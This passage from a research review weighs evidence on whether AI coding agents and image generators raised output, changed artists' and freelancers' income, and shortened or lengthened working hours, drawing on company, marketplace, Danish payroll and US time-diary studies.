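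The researchers conclude that the extra apps did not give people better choices either, which seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that finds a modest audience falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still find one. But total use stayed flat, so a large gain for customers seems unlikely. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more attention to give them. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, where saving time could matter a great deal without adding any downloads.

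### Pull requests at two companies

Company records cover work that is closer to the jobs for which people want a four-day week. In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers who used either one in the week of January 5. It predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without the agents, based on the records of colleagues who never used either. Over the next 115 days, those engineers merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

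The gain did not fade significantly by the end of April. As a check, the researchers tested for an effect as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found none, as expected. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The engineers they studied already had autocomplete and other AI tools, so the 24% gain is in addition to any gain from those tools.

Engineers also merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they did not use one. This comparison is much less convincing, because an engineer on leave neither uses an agent nor merges code, and engineers may use agents most in weeks when their tasks suit them.

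Murphy-Hill and colleagues also drew on 609 survey responses from people who had attended an internal event about the agents. The open-ended questions included what people did with the time they saved. One wrote, "This has freed me up to do more PRs", meaning pull requests. Another used the time to come up with ideas for the team. A senior developer gave the agent a task and then reviewed other people's code or went to meetings while it worked. None of the published quotations mentions finishing earlier. The researchers chose the quotations as illustrations and did not count the answers, so they don't show how common each use was.

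A smaller software company reported a larger increase. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

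That is 2.09 times as many, but AI probably explains only part of it. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave estimates of only 14–18%, which they think understate a gain that grows with use. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

Engineers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap. The company did not have to undo more changes afterwards, so the lighter review did no obvious harm in the period studied, although some faults take longer to appear.

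Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. An employer would subtract this cost from the productivity gain before sharing any of it with workers.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found no clear gain in merged pull requests from access to better models. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days, and most of its users went back to the weaker Opus 4.8. The paper compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to 4.3). Developers who switched to a newer model at other times in 2026 merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not switch (interval −4.9%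 to 10.2%).

These results are weaker evidence against the benefits of better models than the title suggests. Developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample Hua checked, 95% of pull requests had been merged by the person who wrote them, so a merge rarely showed that a colleague had approved the work. The comparison of weekly output covers only one week on either side of each upgrade, which is too short for people to learn what else a new model can do. Demirer and colleagues followed early users of Claude Code for longer and saw their gains in commits rise sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A large improvement in a model may change which tasks developers hand over to it, while smaller improvements may have little effect on how much they finish.

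### Trials that compare work with and without AI

Randomized trials avoid the bias that arises when developers choose whether to adopt a tool. Older trials generally favoured AI. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three field experiments with 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks with an early version of Copilot. A laboratory experiment on a single small programming task reported a gain of 55.8%.

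*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of output and speed published between 2022 and 2025. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average developer with AI would do better than about 63% of developers without it. The effect was 0.73 in laboratories, but only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The effects in companies and open-source projects were not significantly different from zero, although only three of the studies took place in companies. Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained, while real projects require people to understand existing code and coordinate with others. The review covers too few studies of agents to settle what current tools can do.

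To judge whether AI could shorten the work week, the time tasks take is a more useful measure than output. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has run two trials in which developers recorded how long their tasks took (METR 2026). In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmer Simon Willison noted at the time that the 16 developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. That gap is still a good reason to be cautious about self-reports, but the trial is a poor guide to the effects of tools released since.

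METR began a second trial in August 2025. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. The trial therefore left out many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most, and METR considers its results only weak evidence about the size of the gain.

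Developers report much larger gains when asked directly. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much as without AI. Even a 1.4-fold gain across the whole job would let people do 40 hours of their old work in less than 29. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

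Estimates based on finished code can also exaggerate the saving. Epoch AI, a research institute, had AI models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need for each pull request in OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the core contributors' working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. An engineer without AI would have built less in a day or built something else. A researcher at METR (2026) had earlier called time savings of this kind "a soft upper bound" on the true gain.

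### What the gains are worth in hours

The table shows the main results as time savings, converted with the earlier formula as though each result measured the whole job. METR's trials measured time directly, so their results need no conversion.

| Result | Change | Time saving | A 40-hour week becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits, all tools (Demirer and colleagues) | +180% | 64% | 14 h 17 min |
| Pull requests at the smaller company (He and colleagues) | +46% | 32% | 27 h 24 min |
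| Releases, all tools (Demirer and colleagues) | +30% | 23% | 30 h 46 min |
| Merged pull requests at Microsoft (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | +24% | 19% | 32 h 15 min |
| Task time, returning developers (METR) | −18% | 18% | 32 h 48 min |
| Task time, new recruits (METR) | −4% | 4% | 38 h 24 min |

If Microsoft's 24% increase in output went entirely to shorter hours, a 40-hour week would fall to about 15 minutes more than a four-day week of 32 hours. Even on this generous assumption, the uncertainty is large, since the interval around the estimate corresponds to a week of about 30 to 35 hours.

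But pull requests are only part of an engineer's job. If they take up half of a 40-hour week, as coding did in the earlier example, the 19% saving frees 3.9 hours and leaves a week of just over 36 hours.

Developers also change what they do when AI speeds up one kind of work. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old job would now take six hours, a saving of 25%, even though she writes twice as many pull requests. The four extra pull requests may also be less valuable than the first four, since she did not think them worth doing when they took an hour each.

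Most of these studies also do not record hours. Microsoft's figure is merged pull requests per engineer per day, however many hours the engineer worked. If the adopters had increased their week from 40 hours to 44, their output per hour would have risen by only 13%, and producing their old output would still take about 35.5 hours. At the smaller company, developers' active days did rise, from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and more of their activity took place outside normal hours. Pull requests rose 109% per developer but 94% per active day, and the increase per hour is unknown.

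Agents make working hours harder to record, even for researchers. Some developers in METR's second trial worked on something else while an agent finished a task, and found it difficult to report how long the agent's task had taken. If a developer supervises two agents for an hour and records an hour for each task, she counts one hour of work as two, which makes AI look slower than it is.

Other omissions make the gain look too small. Pull requests at the smaller company grew larger, so counting them misses some of the extra output. Microsoft's estimate leaves out the effect of earlier AI tools, and both company studies end in April 2026, before stronger models came out. If developers spend half the week on pull requests, gains of 24–46% would free about four to six hours, less than the eight hours that a four-day week requires. This range is rough and applies to companies where developers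 use agents heavily.

The review bottleneck limits extra output more than it limits free time. A team that uses the time it saves to go home earlier does not submit more pull requests, so its reviewers have little extra to read unless AI makes each request longer. The employer gives up some additional releases, but if those would have attracted as few users as most of the new apps in Apple's store, it would lose much less by shortening the week than the growth in code suggests.

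## What image generators did to the output and income of artists and designers

Many illustrators, photographers and designers have no employer who could give them a day off when a tool saves them a day's work, as a software company could for its engineers. They sell pictures through online marketplaces or take jobs from clients one at a time, and anyone with the same image generator can compete with them. For them, a faster tool means lower prices, more rivals or fewer customers, as it eventually did for the freelance illustrator in the earlier example.

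Marketplaces keep dated records of uploads, sales and job offers, so researchers could track what happened when image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, arrived. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and a rival generator, Midjourney, followed in July.

### A stock-image site that admitted AI

Stock-image sites sell ready-made pictures, such as a photograph of a woman filling up her car for an article on petrol prices. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest sites, which offers almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist receives 33% of the price of each image a buyer uses, or about $1 on a $30 plan for ten images. The site charges the same for every picture, so artists who work faster cannot attract buyers by charging less.

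In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. Because of copyright concerns, the site did not allow AI images that show real brands. Goldberg and Lam therefore compared the change in ordinary searches with the change in brand searches. They collected 3.3 million images from 1,841 search terms, 395 of which were brands such as Starbucks.

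The table shows the effect from the seventh month after the announcement.

| | All images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Artists uploading | +88% | −22% |
| Images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sell | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

The paper's introduction gives smaller increases, 78% for new images and 39% for sales, because it presents logarithmic coefficients as percentages without converting them.

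Artists began to leave before the first AI image arrived. In the six months after the announcement, uploads of human-made images fell by about 14%. The average quality of those images rose, so Goldberg and Lam think weaker artists left first. The later fall of 22% may include some artists who stayed and switched to AI, since the figure counts only people who uploaded a human-made image that month.

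Buyers benefited because they paid the same prices and could choose from a wider variety of pictures, many of them unlike anything the site had offered before. Sales grew proportionally more in small, specialized searches, where buyers previously had little choice. Human artists fared slightly better in searches for pictures of people. The site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, and an artist who hires a model can get one more easily than an artist who generates a face.

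Fixed prices did not protect artists' income, because each picture became harder to sell. Before the policy, about 24% of new images in ordinary searches found a buyer, so an illustrator who uploaded 100 pictures a month at $1 each would have earned $24. At the new rate of about 19%, she would have to upload about 125 pictures to earn the same amount. If an image tool made her 25% faster, which is the gain a four-day week requires, she would need all of that gain to earn $24 in the same hours as before. If she kept working by hand for those hours, she would earn $19. The sales rates are averages, and Goldberg and Lam did not observe what any artist earned or how long she worked.

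### Lost attention on Pixiv

On Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style art, artists post most of their pictures for free. They earn money when viewers who like the pictures buy a subscription, a commissioned drawing or a printed book. If fewer people notice an illustrator's work, she can lose income even when prices stay the same.

On October 3, 2022, the American company Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were made with AI, but only 4% of new comics were, because the software could not yet keep a character's face and clothes the same from panel to panel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) therefore compares illustrators with comic artists, using records of every post on the site until March 2023.

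After the launch, illustrators already on the site uploaded 10.1% fewer posts relative to comic artists. Illustrators who linked to a shop or paid subscription uploaded 14.3% fewer. The most productive 1% cut back by about 15%, while the least productive half posted about 7% more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches and details. These figures measure the gap between illustrators and comic artists, who may also have been harmed. Comic artists' protection depended on a weakness of 2022 software that may not have lasted.

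The loss of attention was larger. Viewers can bookmark posts, and Pixiv records the date of every bookmark. Bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. A small gap had already opened in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute it to an exceptionally large comics fair in August. This earlier gap makes the exact size of the fall less certain, but the gap after the launch was much wider. It was widest for the characters and series that attracted the most AI pictures, as one would expect if AI caused it.

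Very little of the competition came from established illustrators. Fewer than 0.5% of them switched mainly to AI, although Pixiv's records would not show anyone who used AI only for sketches. Illustrators who joined after the launch produced about 90% of the AI content. These newcomers, who had not been in the trade, uploaded an average of 15.3 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

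Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found a larger drop in uploads on the art site DeviantArt. Digital artists there published 21% fewer works than craft artists after the site introduced its own image generator in November 2022. DeviantArt also began to include members' work in AI training by default, so some artists may have held pictures back to keep them out of the training data. Kim and colleagues add that Lin followed popular, highly active artists, who also cut back most on Pixiv.

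Neither study recorded working hours. An illustrator who posts 10% less may well be working less, but she has lost part of her audience and her time off is unpaid.

### Freelance jobs in the first year

The first estimates in money came from freelance sites, where clients commission custom work. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After DALL-E 2 came out, designers, image editors and artists got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than they would have if they had followed the trend in less affected occupations. Writers and editors had almost identical losses after the release of ChatGPT, at 2% and 5.2%.

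The higher figures often quoted for image work, 3.7% fewer jobs and 9.4% lower earnings, come from the August 2023 working paper, which Koziatek (2023) described in *Study*. The researchers have since revised the figures downwards.

Freelancers in the sample earned around $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss is about $10. Earnings fell further than the number of jobs, which implies that the average job paid roughly 3% less, a much smaller drop than the 20% price cut in the earlier example of the freelance illustrator. But Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same researchers, reports that the losses were still growing when the data ended. The sample also excludes anyone who had closed their account by April 2023, so it probably misses some of the worst-hit people. Upwork's records of hours were too incomplete to use.

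Freelancers with higher past earnings and better ratings lost at least as much as others, and possibly more. Hui and colleagues suggest that AI helped weaker freelancers catch up, and that the best ones kept their prices high while a cheap substitute became available. If so, skill gave these freelancers less bargaining power than it gave employees at the patenting firms described earlier.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) counts job postings instead of earnings. It covers 1.4 million postings on a large freelance site between July 2021 and July 2023, and compares postings for work that AI could do with postings for data entry, audio and video jobs. After the image generators appeared, postings fell by 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling, or 17% for the two combined. In the eight months after ChatGPT came out, postings fell by 30% for writing, 21% for software,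 apps and websites, and 10% for engineering.

The 17% fall in image postings depends heavily on the averaging method. Design and 3D modelling rose from 27.6% of the site's postings before the image generators to 30.2% afterwards, while the comparison jobs rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. Across the whole site, then, image postings fell by only about 1% relative to the comparison jobs. The 17% seems to come from averaging the changes over job types and 61 countries, which gives a small market as much weight as a large one. The site-wide calculation still gives falls of 28% for writing and 13% for software, so those estimates are more reliable. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes a similar result from Liu and colleagues, who studied Upwork in 2023 and found a significant drop in demand for writing and coding, but none for images.

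Programmers at large companies finished more work with AI and kept their salaries, while freelance programmers saw clients post fewer jobs. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that applications per posting rose by 8.6% for writing and software work, and that clients' budgets rose by 5.7%. Clients may have started doing the simplest jobs themselves and posting only the harder ones. That would hurt beginners most, which is consistent with a review of the research in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). In the study by Teutloff and colleagues mentioned earlier, the extra demand for machine-learning programmers went to skilled ones, while beginners found fewer jobs.

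### What has happened since

Most of these studies end in 2023, when visible errors such as extra fingers could still show that a picture was made by AI. The newest data from Upwork concern work that AI has created. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) reports that fixed-price postings related to AI had budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same line of work and the same month. The researchers all work for OpenAI or Upwork, which both benefit from good news about AI and freelancing, and the figure covers every kind of work on the site, not just art and design. The budgets are also for whole projects, so a freelancer who needs 52% more time for an AI-related project earns no more per hour. Those postings ask for slightly more tasks, in less familiar combinations.

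Prices seem to have fallen a great deal at the cheap end of the market. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a set of interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh, includes an account by Sajjad Hossain, a student who used to work in graphic design. His circle had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but designers now accept one, two or three. "The easier the work became, the more the pricing came down," he says. Hossain blames inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva.

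A designer who charges two dollars a logo has to sell five to earn what two used to bring in. AI may well let her work that fast, since Hossain says it does the basic tasks in two minutes. But she would also need two and a half times as many customers, and whether she can find them depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Hossain gave up and moved to academic writing. Other clients now bring a picture they generated themselves, which the designer has to redo.

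These are a few people's recollections, and they offer little evidence of what an established designer in a rich country can charge. But they show how a tool can save most of the time a job takes without giving the person doing it any free time.

### Artists who use the tools, and artists on salaries

The studies of marketplaces mostly measured harm to people who did not use AI, but people who use it can gain. Goldberg and Lam cite a 2024 study by Zhou and Lee, which found that artists produced more and better work after they adopted image generators. Kim and colleagues note that the same study found the work as a whole became less novel. If many artists use the same tool to make more pictures that resemble each other, each picture will probably be worth less.

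Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to complete two illustrations for passages from novels. They argue that AI can lower the quality of the final picture, because extra effort improves an AI-assisted picture less than one made by hand. This fits the model by Fahn and colleagues, in which some firms accept passable work.

National statistics show no general collapse in artists' earnings. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) compared American artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, using government data from 2017 to 2024. Earnings were nearly the same in both groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the more exposed one. Employment grew more slowly in some exposed occupations in 2023, though not in every version of the analysis. Makridis explains in the W. P. Carey School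 of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) that artists who adopted AI seemed to earn slightly more, but the estimate was very uncertain. He also cautions that the research covers only the technology's early days.

This is less reassuring for illustrators than it sounds, because the exposure ratings measure how much *language* models can help with an occupation's tasks. Composers score 0.70, animators 0.54 and dancers 0.04. An occupation could lose many customers to Midjourney and still be rated only moderately exposed. The averages also include musicians, actors and producers, so they could easily hide a loss among people who draw for a living.

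Makridis's results on hours are more relevant to the four-day week. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis reports that total hours worked in the more exposed artistic occupations rose from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024. Earnings rose modestly in 2023 and then lost some of that gain. AI may not be the cause, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. But the data show no sign that artists more exposed to AI were working less.

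An employer could give its staff designers a shorter week, but there is little evidence on what has happened to their hours and pay. One of Makridis's sources, which covers mainly salaried artists, shows similar pay trends in more and less exposed occupations up to 2024. Adobe, which sells image software to many of these designers, surveyed and interviewed creative workers in 2025 and 2026, but its *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) gives no figures for hours or pay. It reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. But Adobe had to change its source of postings in between, so the rise could reflect the new source.

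In interviews, designers said that AI took over early drafts and finishing work, and that they spent more of their time choosing between ideas and dealing with clients. Some now have days to prepare a pitch that used to take weeks. Clients who learn that a designer can work faster may ask for the work sooner, and then the time saved doesn't give the designer a shorter week. Adobe's researchers expect that the most visible change for managers "may not be shorter projects" but a different use of the time within them.

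### Who gained

The clearest gains went to buyers. Subscribers to the stock-image site got more choice for the same money, and people who need a logo can get one for less. Some of the designers Adobe questioned were losing social media work because clients had begun to make the pictures themselves, which saves those clients the whole fee.

Platforms that sell pictures probably gained too. Goldberg and Lam conclude that the stock-image site benefited from its policy, though they did not see its accounts. If existing subscribers merely used up more of their monthly allowance, the site would have paid out more to artists and earned nothing extra. Pixiv makes money from advertising, premium memberships and a 10% commission on what artists sell, so it can profit from AI pictures that attract visitors even if its older illustrators lose viewers. Upwork is more at risk because it sells people's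 work. Hui and colleagues estimate that it would lose about $34 million of its $689 million annual revenue if AI reduced all the work on the site as much as it reduced image work.

The headline of Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, oversimplifies Goldberg and Lam's result for artists. Sales on the stock-image site rose by 48%, so artists as a group very probably earned more in royalties. But 88% more people shared the money, and average sales per artist fell by about a fifth. Some of the sales went to newcomers using AI, who had no share before, and many of them may be content with a small income from pictures that took minutes to make.

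Much of this came at the expense of established artists who kept working by hand, who lost sales on the stock-image site and attention on Pixiv. Many of them may also have helped build the tools, since developers trained image generators on enormous numbers of existing pictures. Kim and colleagues note that AI companies rarely pay the people whose work they train on. Goldberg and Lam think the evidence that AI images replace human-made ones may justify some compensation, which would give those artists a share of the gain whether or not they use the software.

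## Whether time saved by AI shortens the working day

Most people who use AI at work are employees, so their employers have a say in whether they take the time it saves off or spend it on other work.

### How much time workers say they save

In a November 2024 survey of American workers, people who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, put this at 2.2 hours of a 40-hour week. The average saving across all workers, including those who did not use AI, was 1.4%.

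The three economists now repeat the survey every quarter and publish the results as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The average time saved across all workers rose by a third between early 2025 and early 2026, and it more than doubled in business and finance jobs. Some of this growth comes from new users. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog reports that more people are using the tools, and using them more often.

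Other surveys give higher figures for users. According to Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*, the median European user saves three hours a week, and a few save far more. Software developers report saving an average of 3.9 hours a week in the *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* from DX, a company that tracks the performance of engineering teams.

| Survey | Who | Share of hours saved | Saving in a 40-hour week |
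|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, November 2024 | US workers who use AI | 5.4% | 2 h 10 min |
| Bick and colleagues, November 2024 | All US workers | 1.4% | 34 min |
| Bick and colleagues, early 2026 | All US workers | 2.2% | 52 min |
| Bick and colleagues, early 2026 | US workers in business and finance | 3.2% | 1 h 17 min |
| Human Progress, 2026 | Median European user | 7.7% | 3 h 5 min |
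| DX, early 2026 | Software developers | about 10% | 3 h 54 min |

A four-day week requires saving eight hours a week. Developers save about half that, which is close to what the pull requests at Microsoft implied. Employees in Schawbel's survey reported saving more than ten hours, well above all of these figures.

Even the lower figures probably overstate how much the week could shrink. Bick and colleagues ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The users' answers can include time for work they would never have done by hand. People also misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

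The averages are low partly because AI use is limited within most occupations and tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. The share of tasks for which at least half of workers use AI is even smaller, at less than 3%.

### What Danish payroll records show

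Surveys of time savings don't measure what happened to the working day afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked workers' survey answers to official records of their pay and hours. In late 2024, they and Statistics Denmark surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. The respondents worked in 11 occupations especially exposed to AI, including software development, marketing, journalism, law, office work and teaching. The records run to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

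Workers who used chatbots earned 4% to 9% more than similar workers who did not, but they had already done so before chatbots existed. The researchers therefore compared how the two groups' earnings and hours changed after November 2022. They found no difference in either, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%, which for hours is 48 minutes in a 40-hour week.

The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. It also held where employers encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them. No single occupation showed a significant effect, though these estimates are much less precise. Most of these workers negotiate with their employers every year, so long contracts are unlikely to explain the lack of change.

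About 85% of users in the survey put some of the time they saved into other tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the same tasks that AI had sped up. Fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. AI also created work. Teachers had to detect homework written by AI, legal professionals wrote rules for using it, and developers adjusted coding assistants to fit their projects. Among users whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 8% had taken on such new tasks, and the share was about twice as high where employers had promoted them. Even among people who had never used a chatbot, 4% said that AI had given them more to do.

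The researchers could have missed small changes in hours. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their work time, or 67 minutes of a 40-hour week. The records rule out a fall in hours of more than 2%, so users can't have taken all of that time off, but they could have taken half of it without the change being detected. The records may also miss it when a salaried employee leaves early on Friday or answers messages at night, because her employer can keep reporting her contracted hours.

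Comparing users with non-users would also miss any change that affected both groups equally. Humlum and Vestergaard think such a change is unlikely, because the 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20%.

### How much of the gain reached Danish workers' pay

In the 2025 version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3–7% of users' productivity gains reached them as higher earnings. At that rate, a designer who earns $1,200 a week and saves the average amount of time would get a raise of $1 to $2.40 a week.

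The main text of the 2026 version no longer gives this estimate, and its other results are too imprecise to replace it. A time saving of 2.8% raises output per hour by 2.9%, so an earnings effect of up to 2% would mean that as much as 70% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay. The earlier version ruled out earnings effects above 1%, which would limit that share to about 35%, but its data ended in June 2024.

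Workers' answers suggest the true figure is low. When the researchers asked chatbot users whether the tools had affected their earnings, 97.7% said no. Average reported gains ranged from nothing to 0.5%, depending on occupation and employer, which is at most about a sixth of the average productivity gain. The 3–7% figure is still plausible, but it should not be quoted as a finding of the current version.

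The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and these users tended to move into better-paid work where chatbots were more useful. But Humlum and Vestergaard did not compare them with other people who switched occupation, and many people switch for higher pay. There were also too few of these users to raise the average.

The biggest gap in the Danish evidence is that the records end before coding agents came into use. The developers in the survey were reporting on chatbots, so their unchanged hours do not show what happened at companies such as Microsoft once engineers had agents.

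### Longer days in American time diaries

Time diaries can capture work that payroll records miss, such as an hour on the laptop after dinner. In the American Time Use Survey, people account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used the survey to compare occupations more and less exposed to generative AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They left out the technology sector to focus on industries that use AI rather than invent it.

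Between 2022 and 2023, the working week grew by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI than in one at the 25th. That difference is more than a tenth of the average respondent's 35.2-hour week. Leisure fell by 3.85 hours. The comparison accounts for age, education and family, and for changes that affected a whole state or industry. Hours did not increase for people in occupations where they were already very long.

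The researchers also studied 124,385 diaries from 2004 to 2023, this time measuring exposure by having a language model compare job descriptions with the most influential AI patents. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure added 2.25 hours of work a week, or 1.15 hours when they looked only at changes within the same occupation. The lost leisure was mostly time for relaxing, socializing and travelling, while screen time hardly changed.

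It is hard to believe that ChatGPT alone accounts for the 3.75 hours. A year later, Americans who used generative AI said it saved them only 2.2 hours a week, and many people in exposed occupations did not use it. The diaries do not record who used it. The published statistics imply a margin of error from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours, so the true effect could be much smaller. There is also only one year of data before ChatGPT, which is too little to tell whether hours in exposed occupations were already rising, perhaps as offices recovered from the pandemic.

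Each person in the survey describes a single day, which the researchers multiply by seven to estimate a week. At least a quarter of respondents did no work on their day, so a higher average could mean that people took fewer days off rather than worked longer days. In the twenty-year data, the link held when the researchers excluded weekends and people who were absent from work, which makes the 1.15 hours the more credible figure. Makridis likewise found that total hours rose in the artistic occupations most exposed to AI.

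### Why a better tool could lengthen the day

Jiang and colleagues explain longer hours with Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1987 model of employment contracts. In this model, an employer cannot observe how hard a worker works, only her output, which also depends on luck. The employer therefore pays her a fixed sum plus a share of what she produces.

Take the designer from the first example, who brings in $50 an hour and earns $1,200 for 40 hours. Suppose her pay consists of a fixed $200 and half of the $2,000 she brings in. Each extra hour earns her $25, but also tires her more than the hour before. In the simplest version, her *h*th hour costs her *c* × *h* dollars' worth of effort. She stops when another hour would cost her more than it pays:

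*h* = *βp*/*c*,

where *β* is her share of output and *p* is the value of an hour's work. With *β* at 0.5, *p* at $50 and *c* at 0.625, she works 40 hours.

The employer chooses the share. A larger one makes her work longer, but it also makes her pay depend more on luck, and he has to compensate her for the risk. The share that balances the two is

*β* = *p*²/(*p*² + *N*).

*N* is larger when her output depends more on luck, when she dislikes risk more and when she finds effort harder. Here *N* is 2,500, which gives the share of one half.

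AI can lengthen her week in three ways. The first is making each hour more productive. If *p* rises by 2.9%, the average gain that Danish users reported, the employer raises her share to 51.4% and she works 42 hours and 19 minutes. This is the substitution effect again. If AI replaced part of her contribution and so lowered *p*, she would work less. When Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by how far AI complements people's work instead of replacing it, the increase in hours in the twenty-year data was indeed somewhat larger, at 2.8 hours. Wages were also higher in the occupations where AI complements work more.

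The second is monitoring, because software that tracks work shows the employer more clearly how hard people work and so reduces *N*. A 10% reduction in *N* would raise the designer's share to 52.6% and her week to 42 hours and 6 minutes. To test this, the researchers looked at 65 occupations whose members could work from home when the pandemic began in 2020. They ranked the occupations by how closely AI could monitor the work. Weekly hours then rose by 2.2 more at the 75th percentile than at the 25th. Self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such increase. This supports the explanation, although they make up only about a tenth of the survey.

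The third concerns what the designer could get elsewhere. The employer has to set her fixed pay, here $200, high enough to keep her. In the basic model, a better outside offer raises that sum but does not change her hours, so Jiang and colleagues add an income effect, which leads her to work less as she becomes better off. If the gains from AI go to employers or customers, she is no better off and has no reason to cut back. In this account, weak outside options prevent the rise in income that would have shortened her day, but they do not lengthen it by themselves.

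The evidence for this third part is mixed. Where employers struggled to keep staff, the increase in working hours associated with AI was 2.9 hours a week smaller, enough to cancel the average increase. Where workers had more bargaining power by a second measure, the increase was only 0.75 hours smaller. Employees in jobs more exposed to AI rated their employers less than 1% lower on the review site Glassdoor. More of them also left voluntarily for larger firms or more senior roles, which suggests that their job options elsewhere were improving.

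Employers, at least, seem to have gained. An extra hour in a company's predicted workweek was associated with a return on assets about a quarter of a percentage point higher.

### The model against the Danish result

The Danish records are hard to reconcile with the first of these explanations. In the version of the model above, hours rise by between one and three times the percentage gain in productivity, whatever the value of *N*. A 2.9% gain should therefore lengthen a 40-hour week by at least 70 minutes, but the records rule out an average increase of more than 48 minutes. The designer works longer because the extra hours pay more, so her pay should also rise, but Danish users' earnings did not change.

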